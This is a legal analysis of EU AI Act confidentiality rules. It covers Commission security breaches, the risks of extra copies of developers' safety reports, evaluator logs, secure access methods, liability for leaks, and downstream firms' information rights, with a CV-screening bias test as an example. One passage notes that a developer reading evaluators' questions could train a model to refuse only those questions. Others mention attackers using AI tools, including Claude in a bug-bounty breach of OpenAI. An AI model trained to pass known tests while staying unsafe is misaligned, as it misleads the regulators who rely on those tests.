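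CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, counted nine serious incidents across all EU bodies in 2025, down from 15 in 2024 (*Threat Landscape Report 2025*). In seven of the nine, the attackers got in through a flaw in software connected to the internet. Where CERT-EU could attribute malicious activity, the largest share came from groups linked to China. A government that wants to build its own powerful models has an obvious use for a training recipe.

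In March 2026 thieves obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. CERT-EU (2026) traced the theft to a tampered version of Trivy, a security scanner that the Commission had installed through ordinary software updates. The Commission's security team received its first alerts five days after the theft. By then the thieves had been able to copy data from the system behind many of the EU's public websites. An extortion group published about 92 gigabytes of this data in compressed form. The key also gave control over other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the thieves had used it to reach them. The stolen data included names, email addresses and some email content, which is far less sensitive than a developer's safety report.

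In the second attack, the attackers used AI tools and reached internal systems. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October 2026, and it disrupted staff services such as leave requests and medical reimbursements for around ten days (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). On 19 November the Commission said it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). Four days later it warned users of EU Academy, its training website for the public, that their names and email addresses had leaked.

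A spokesperson would not say whether the attack was under control (ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026)). Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the attack was still going on and that the Commission suspected a group backed by China.

The AI Office had sent its formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October and was still assessing the answers in early December, so the answers probably arrived while the attack was under way.

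### How much risk a second copy adds

AI companies are vulnerable to theft too. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. They reached its internal code repository before telling OpenAI about the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so it did no known harm, but a spy would not have reported the flaws.

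In 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and stole details of how the company designed its technology. The public learned of the breach from the press more than a year later. EU bodies must report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours, so comparing the number of known breaches would probably make AI companies look more secure than they are.

Such cases do not show that a copy in Brussels is harmless. Suppose the chance that someone steals a document from the developer in a given year is *p*, and the chance that someone steals it from the Commission is *q*. If the two thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

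p + q − pq

The second copy therefore adds q × (1 − p) to the chance of theft. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, it adds 4.5 percentage points. If the developer's security is very poor and *p* is 50%, it still adds 2.5 points. So pointing out that developers get hacked too is a weaker answer to the security objection than it seems.

These figures are invented, and nobody could work out the real ones from the public record. The added risk would be smaller if attackers tended to break into both places through the same software flaw. It would be larger if the Commission attracted attackers by holding several companies' secrets. Each national authority that receives the document adds another copy that could be stolen.

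The formula also shows why deletion matters. At a steady 5% a year, the chance of a theft from the Commission is about 23% over five years but only about 1.3% over three months. An official can remove most of the danger by deleting a list of attack prompts once the developer has fixed the problem. Sending an extract instead of a whole file limits what a successful thief gets.

### Outside experts

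When the Commission appoints outsiders to evaluate a model, their computers become another target, and this risk appears to be real. In 2025, CERT-EU tracked malicious activity against 32 companies that provide services to EU bodies. In one case, a break-in at a provider with access to an EU body's internal systems led to a significant incident.

The European Commission must check an expert's information security before appointing them, and Article 3 of its implementing regulation also requires the expert to maintain "appropriate security protocols" throughout the appointment. But the article sets no minimum standard. For example, it does not say whether an academic may read a safety report on a university laptop. The Commission could settle this in the contract by lending experts locked-down computers and forbidding them to keep files anywhere else.

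The rules on independence also help prevent leaks, because an expert with ties to a rival has a reason to pass secrets on. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer.

Removing an expert is harder. The Commission may, but need not, end an appointment over lax security or if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence. A developer's objection is a ground for removal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria, which concern expertise, independence and diligence. A developer that suspects an expert of careless security will rarely have such proof, but it can still alert the Commission, which can act on its own assessment. Removal also comes too late to protect information the expert has already lost, so the check before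 the appointment matters more.

### Switching off the logs

Under Article 2(3), the Commission can have a developer's logs switched off, which mainly protects the text of the evaluators' questions. If a developer read the 500 questions that the AI Office uses to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, it could train the model to refuse those 500 without fixing its answers to similar ones. The Office would then have to write new questions before testing anyone else's model.

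Security teams also want logs because they help detect theft. The Commission's staff noticed the March theft from the Commission because their systems flagged suspicious use of Amazon's programming interfaces and an unusual volume of network traffic. Afterwards CERT-EU advised organisations to switch on and review the logs that record access to their Amazon accounts. It would be odd for the Commission to ask a developer to switch off such logs while the Commission's evaluators had access to the weights.

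The developer could resolve much of the conflict by keeping a record of connections and switching off the one that stores questions and answers. The connection record would show which account connected, when, from where and how much data it took. That would reveal a thief copying the weights but tell the developer little about the questions. Article 2(3) arguably requires this compromise, since the Commission can disable logs only "to the extent necessary".

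If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator's questions have to pass through them, so a dishonest developer could secretly record the questions even with logs switched off. To prevent this, the Commission would need to inspect the servers or run the tests on a machine that both sides control.

### Access without copying

Under Article 14 of the regulation, developers normally send documents to the Commission digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The signature proves who sent a document and that nobody has altered it since, but does not stop an intruder from reading it. A developer may use registered mail or hand delivery only if sending the document digitally is impossible or exceedingly difficult, so it cannot insist on delivering a paper copy because it considers that safer. These rules cover only documents that a company sends, so they should not prevent officials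 from reading a document where the company keeps it.

| Method | What it protects | What officials would struggle to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room at the developer's premises | The document never leaves, so a thief at the Commission finds only notes | How the file compares with other companies' files, or with a large body of logs |
| Secure data room | No copies on laptops or in email, and a record of every reader | Anything that requires exporting data to the officials' own software |
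| Controlled remote access to a model | The weights stay with the developer | Whether retraining would remove the safeguards, and whether customers get the same model |

A reading room suits short, dangerous documents, such as a list of working attacks. The developer could change the document between visits, but officials can guard against this by keeping a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one character. A thief would gain nothing from the hash because it does not reveal the contents. The developer would still see which documents the officials asked for, and might infer where an investigation was heading. A reading room reduces copying but cannot always avoid it, because the Commission would have to put the relevant pages in the case file if it wanted to fine the developer.

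A data room, like the virtual one the Commission set up for Meta's sensitive documents, works better for long records that several people must search. If the Commission runs the room, a second copy exists and the Commission's security record is relevant again. A room run by the developer avoids the second copy but may let the developer see what officials search for.

Remote access lets officials test how a model behaves without being able to copy it. They could retrain the model on an isolated machine at the developer's site to see whether a thief could remove its safeguards, and take away only the results. They could also buy an ordinary account and compare its answers with those from the test version to check that they are testing the right model. The answers will not match exactly, because models often answer the same question differently and customers may get extra filters, but a large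 difference would need an explanation.

The implementing regulation does not guarantee a developer any of these methods, so the developer should propose one before the Commission sets the conditions of access. The Commission would need a very good reason to refuse such a proposal for model weights, because it can answer nearly all its questions on the developer's machines and no one could control a stolen copy.

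### Compensation for a leak

Article 340 of the Treaty makes the EU liable for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. A developer whose secret leaked from the AI Office could sue in the General Court, normally within five years. It would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage.

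A developer would first have to learn that its documents had been stolen, and neither Article 78 nor the implementing regulation obliges the Commission to tell it. After the March theft, the Commission began meeting affected users of its web hosting service three days after the data appeared online, but a developer that had not yet repaired its safeguards would need to know much sooner.

The best precedent for a claimant involves a careless disclosure by the Commission. Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had secretly given the Commission evidence against his employer. The Commission handed the company documents that helped it identify him, and later failed to warn him that the company planned to have him prosecuted. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable, but halved the damages because Adams had not warned the Commission that the documents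 could identify him, and had gone back to Switzerland. A developer that fails to mark its secrets could similarly lose part of its compensation.

Theft by an outsider is harder to blame on the Commission. If officials had ignored a known software flaw for months, the developer could argue that they had seriously breached their duty to keep its data secure. That argument would probably fail if the thieves had used a flaw that nobody knew about, or a tampered update like the one in March. The Commission would also hold the evidence. In November it declined to describe its countermeasures against the October attack, because doing so could make them less effective.

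The developer then has to show that the leak came from the Commission and not from its own systems. In *Kočner v Europol* (2024), the Court of Justice held the EU's police agency jointly liable with Slovakia for leaked private messages and awarded the claimant €2,000, without making him prove which of them had leaked the messages. But the Court relied on a special rule in the law governing Europol, and the AI Act has no equivalent. A developer can give each recipient a slightly different wording of the same document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Only the wording should vary, because the developer can be fined for incorrect information.

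Even then, the loss is hard to measure. If a rival used a stolen recipe that it would have discovered six months later, the developer lost six months' advantage, and the court would have to estimate what that was worth. The developer could show what it spent finding the recipe, but that amount might be much higher or lower than the profit it lost.

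## How much downstream firms must be told

A downstream firm has more trouble getting information from a model's developer than the AI Office does. The firm cannot fine the developer for a poor answer, and the developer has more reason to withhold information because the firm might be building its own model. Yet the firm is legally responsible for its product, including behaviour that comes from training it knows little about.

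### Two readings of Article 53(1)(b)

Article 53(1)(b) requires the documentation for downstream firms to let them understand the model and comply with the Act (point (i)) and to contain "at a minimum" the items in Annex XII (point (ii)). The article's reservation for trade secrets can conflict with both requirements.

On one reading of Annex XII, a developer must give downstream firms every item on the list and may cite secrecy only when a firm asks for more. The words "at a minimum" support this reading. So does the shortness of the list, because the legislators presumably allowed for secrecy when they kept training methods and design choices for the documentation given to regulators. On the other reading, secrecy can limit even the listed items.

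The text favours the second reading because, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the trade-secret reservation comes before both points and grammatically governs both. If the legislators had wanted it to cover only point (i), they could have placed it within that point.

The reservation protects secrets but does not exempt whole items. If a general description or a confidentiality agreement would keep the secret safe, the developer should still supply the item in that form. Annex XII, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mostly requires general information anyway. For training data, for example, it requires the type, provenance and "curation methodologies". A developer can report that it removed duplicates, advertisements and badly written pages without revealing the cut-off score it used.

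The two readings will therefore usually give the same result for the listed items. Point (i) causes more trouble because it has no list. To comply with the Act, a firm may need a fact that Annex XII does not mention, such as how well the model handles Polish. Point (i) entitles the firm to that fact unless it is genuinely secret, and the developer decides first whether it is.

Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues predicted in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) that most developers would use the reservation to provide as little as possible. The Code of Practice, which came later, leaves its signatories less room to do this.

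### What the Code's form gives firms

The form in Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* marks who should receive each item. Downstream firms should get the items marked for them without having to ask.

| Subject | What downstream firms get | What only authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | |
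| Integration | Required hardware and software, maximum input and output size | |
| Model | General type of architecture, size range, any models it builds on | Key design choices and the reasons for them |
| Training data | Type of data, broad categories of source, general account of curation | Quantity, languages, regions, subject areas, how the developer obtained and selected the data |
| Problems in the data | | Measures against bias and unsuitable sources |
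| Training process | | Methods, reasons, computing power, energy |

Some of the items kept for authorities are hard to justify as secrets. A rival would learn little from being told that a model was trained mainly on English and German data, but that would matter a lot to a firm selling to Polish customers. Under the form, only authorities see the developer's measures against bias, although a firm may have to check its own product for bias. The form has no field for evaluation results, so firms do not get those through it either.

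The form departs from Annex XII on one point. The annex lists the "number of parameters", but the form gives firms only one of eight size ranges. If Annex XII were a strict minimum, a range might not be enough. The Code's drafters apparently thought a range was enough. This supports the second reading, but only modestly, because a voluntary code cannot change the Act.

Under Measure 1.2, in AGORA's copy of the Code, a downstream firm can ask a signatory for additional information, and the signatory must supply it if the firm needs it to understand the model for integration and to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional.

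Signatories may withhold trade secrets from these additional answers. They have no such exception for the items that the form marks for downstream firms, which they promise to supply subject to confidentiality safeguards. In practice, those items are therefore the minimum they have agreed to provide. A signatory that considers its account of data curation too revealing should write a more general one rather than leave the field blank.

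The Code weakens the 14-day limit by leaving "exceptional circumstances" undefined and not requiring reasons for a refusal. A developer could reply on the fourteenth day that the answer is a trade secret, and the downstream firm would have no way to tell whether that was true.

### Whether a firm must keep the file secret

Developers can share more information if recipients must keep it confidential, but it is unclear whether the Act itself imposes that duty on downstream firms. The Code is inconsistent. Its introductory note treats everyone who receives information from the form as bound by Article 78, but the form mentions Article 78 only for information that goes to the AI Office and national authorities.

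Article 78(1) binds anyone "involved in the application of this Regulation" to confidentiality. This arguably includes a downstream firm that uses the model documentation to make its own product comply, but that reading stretches the phrase, because a company that obeys a law is not normally involved in applying it. Also, most of Article 78 is about the work of authorities, such as inspections and requests for data.

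Developers have a better argument under Article 53(7), which extends the confidentiality duties of Article 78 to "any information or documentation" obtained under Article 53 and does not limit those duties to authorities. A downstream firm obtains its file under Article 53, so it probably must keep the file confidential.

A developer would still be unwise to rely only on Article 78's duty of confidentiality. The fines in Article 99(4) do not cover breaches of that duty, although member states may set penalties for other infringements. Article 78 also does not clearly forbid a firm from using what it has read. An engineer could study the developer's account of its data curation and apply the same ideas to the firm's own model without disclosing anything.

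A contract can forbid this, limit who reads the file, and require the firm to return it. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, using a secret in breach of such a contract is unlawful, so the developer could sue under trade secret law as well as for breach of contract.

Developers can probably require downstream firms to accept reasonable confidentiality terms before receiving the file, because the reservation in Article 53(1)(b) lets developers protect their trade secrets. They should not use those terms for other purposes. For example, a clause that stopped a firm from complaining to the AI Office would not protect a secret from competitors.

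The confidentiality terms must also let the downstream firm meet its own obligations under the Act. The maker of a high-risk system has to prepare technical documentation for authorities and instructions for its customers, and both may have to describe the model's limitations. If the contract forbade all disclosure, the firm could not comply with both the contract and the Act.

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

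When a firm builds a high-risk system, Article 25(4) also requires it and its supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The agreement must enable the firm to comply fully with the Act. The current text names AI models among the things suppliers provide.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, lists what such an agreement could cover, much of which goes beyond Annex XII. A supplier might report the results of its bias assessments, known gaps in its data, conditions that worsen performance, and security flaws it finds later. It could also share logs when the downstream firm suspects its system has become risky.

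The trade-secret clause in Article 25(5) does not mention these agreements. It covers only "paragraphs 2 and 3", as the table shows.

| Provision | What it requires | Express protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | A model developer gives firms the downstream file | Yes, in the same provision |
| Article 25(2) | The maker of an AI system helps a company that turns it into a high-risk system | Yes, in Article 25(5) |
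| Article 25(3) | A manufacturer takes responsibility for certain AI inside its product | Yes, in Article 25(5) |
| Article 25(4) | A supplier and the maker of a high-risk system agree what help the supplier will give | None in the article |

The reference to paragraph 3 is odd, because that paragraph does not require anyone to share information. The legislators may have meant paragraph 4. A court might be reluctant to read it that way, since doing so would deprive firms of information the article appears to give them.

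A developer could instead cite Recital 88 of the AI Act, under which suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets". A recital can guide a court's interpretation, but it cannot add an exception that conflicts with the article. The downstream firm could also answer that reading a document under a confidentiality agreement does not compromise the secret. The text therefore gives the firm a somewhat stronger claim to secret information under Article 25(4) than under Article 53(1)(b).

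That claim covers only "necessary" information. Schnurr would require the firm to link each request to a specific duty under the Act, and would let it ask for more when the model has more influence on the system's risks. A recruitment firm could then ask for more information about a model that scores candidates than about one that only converts CVs into a standard layout. The test seems sensible, though the parties could still disagree about how much influence a model has.

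Schnurr also argues that a supplier should owe these duties only to a firm it has a direct contract with about the high-risk system. Many firms rent a model through a cloud company. Their agreement would be with that company, which would have to get the information from the developer. The Act largely does not specify what the developer then owes the cloud company.

More controversially, Schnurr would let a supplier avoid the duty by clearly prohibiting high-risk uses, unless it knew about such a use and accepted it. Schnurr acknowledges that the legislators put such an exception in Article 25(2) but not in Article 25(4), and so argues from proportionality and the supplier's freedom to conduct a business. The project received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow duty, although the views are Schnurr's own. Even without a legal exception,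 a ban would often deter high-risk uses, because a firm that ignored it would break its contract and might lose access to the model.

Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold do not have to prepare documentation for downstream firms. Article 25(4) has a separate open-source exception, but it does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that posts its weights online could therefore need a written agreement with a firm it has never heard of. On Schnurr's reading, it would not need one, because it has no contract with the firm about the system.

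The 2026 amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Only the Commission enforces the chapter on models, but Article 25 is outside that chapter, so a national authority could probably fine a model developer for refusing to make an agreement.

### When firms can use these rights

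The written agreements for recruitment tools will probably become compulsory on 2 December 2027, along with the other postponed high-risk duties, because Article 25 is in the same part of the Act.

The downstream file is due earlier, but developers have until August 2027 to prepare it for models that were on the market before August 2025. A recruitment firm that builds on one of those older models might receive its first file only four months before its own duties begin. Negotiating for the information now would be safer, especially if the firm is about to sign a supply contract that runs past 2027.

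### An example: a tool that screens CVs

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined what the maker of a recruitment tool would have to find out. Working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they divided the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Their hypothetical tool extracts facts from CVs, scores each candidate against the job description and gives recruiters a shortlist. It uses another company's language model without training it further.

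Suppose a firm builds such a tool for Polish employers and worries that the tool gives lower scores to people who took parental leave. The model's developer has signed the Code.

| What the firm wants to know | What the downstream file offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model learned from much Polish text | The data type and broad sources, such as web crawling | Languages and regions |
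| Whether data filtering removed some groups' writing | A general description of curation | The criteria and their effect on each group |
| Whether the developer looked for bias in the data | Nothing | The measures it took |
| How the model performed in bias tests | Nothing specific | Methods and results |
| Whether an update will change candidates' scores | Version names and release dates | Advance notice and a comparison with the old version |

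The developer may have to disclose more than the form requires. Article 53(1)(b)(i) requires the file to give downstream firms a good understanding of the model's limitations, which would include a finding from the developer's own tests that the model penalises career breaks. A court should be sceptical if the developer claims that this result is confidential business information, because the developer can disclose the weakness without revealing the test questions or how it trained the model.

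Scholars differ on how much a downstream firm needs to know about a model's training data. Hermanns and colleagues considered a tool, built on a language model, that ranks university applicants. They concluded that its maker would have to examine the training data for bias, including the data used to train the language model, and doubted that the documentation given to downstream firms would make this possible. The maker had also retrained the model on the university's past decisions, but they did not think this would solve the problem.

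For a tool that involves no further training, Punzi and colleagues' sample questions about data sources and design choices concern the *testing* data. This fits Article 10, which applies most of its data requirements only to testing data when a system is developed without training a model. Lawyers could argue about whether a system built on a trained language model qualifies. If it does, the firm building the system needs far less information about the model developer's data, and its own tests matter more.

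### What the firm can test for itself

The firm can learn a lot about the tool without the developer's help. Punzi and colleagues suggest testing the tool on simulated applicants from different groups, and removing specific details from CVs to see how the scores change.

To check for a parental-leave penalty, the firm could take 1,000 CVs and make a second version of each that differs only in a one-year career break. Suppose the tool shortlists everyone above a fixed score, and adding the break changes the result for 100 candidates. If the tool neither favoured nor penalised breaks overall, about 50 of them should lose their place and 50 should gain one, and either number would rarely fall outside 40 to 60 by chance. If 80 lose their place and 20 gain one, the tool is almost certainly penalising the break.

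This test shows the penalty but not its cause, which could be the model's training or the firm's own instructions to the model. The firm can rewrite the instructions and run the test again. If the penalty remains, the firm can ask the developer a precise question, which is much harder to refuse than a general request for information about bias.

Tests also go out of date, because a developer that offers its model over the internet can update it, and the new version may score the same CV differently. The firm should therefore ask for advance notice of changes and for continued access to the old version while it repeats its tests. The developer can grant both requests without revealing a secret.

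Punzi and colleagues think access to the more detailed file prepared for regulators would let firms take the measures they need. It would help, but a recruitment firm rarely needs every detail of how the model was trained. It mostly needs to know how the model behaves, where it fails and when it will change. If a question can be answered only from secret data, an independent auditor could examine the data and give the firm the conclusion. Schnurr suggests using a trusted third party in this way, and the provider and the firm could arrange this by contract.

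### What the firm can do if the developer refuses

The firm can first try to negotiate, but a small firm has little bargaining power against a large developer. Standard terms would help. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend some, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. Until it does, firms can borrow from existing templates, such as the model clauses that lawyers drafted with the Commission's support for public bodies that buy AI.

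A firm can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must identify the developer's contact point, describe the facts, name the provisions the firm thinks the developer has broken, and explain why. A good complaint about the CV tool would quote the request, attach the parental-leave test and explain which legal duty the missing information affects. The Commission can then request the information from the developer or ask it to take measures to comply.

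The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to act on a complaint and does not guarantee the firm an order for disclosure. A firm that is still choosing between suppliers might also have no right to complain, although this is when the downstream file would be most useful. Developers owe the file to firms that "intend to integrate" a model, but the right to complain belongs to downstream providers, which the Act defines as firms that integrate one.

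If a national authority later investigates the CV tool, it can get missing details about the model through the AI Office. Article 78 would normally prevent the authority from passing the model developer's secrets to the firm that made the tool, so the authority could know more than the firm about why the tool fails.

The downstream firm's remaining option is to change supplier. It would have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests, and a more open developer might have a worse model. With an open-source model, the firm can also test the model's internal workings and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it may not receive any documentation written for downstream firms. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reported that compliance information for high-risk systems was difficult to obtain, particularly with open-source models.

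### How much firms receive in practice

There is little evidence of what developers actually send to downstream firms. Hermanns and colleagues made a prediction, Schnurr analysed what suppliers ought to share, and Punzi and colleagues worked with one bank on an imagined system. None of them surveyed firms or compared the files that different developers provide. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies publish, not what they give customers in confidence.

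A useful study would ask downstream firms for the files they have received from model developers and check them against each item in Annex XII. It would also record how often the firms asked for more information, how long the developers took to reply and what reasons they gave for any refusals. The researchers would need the developers' permission to read many of the files, because the firms had signed confidentiality terms.
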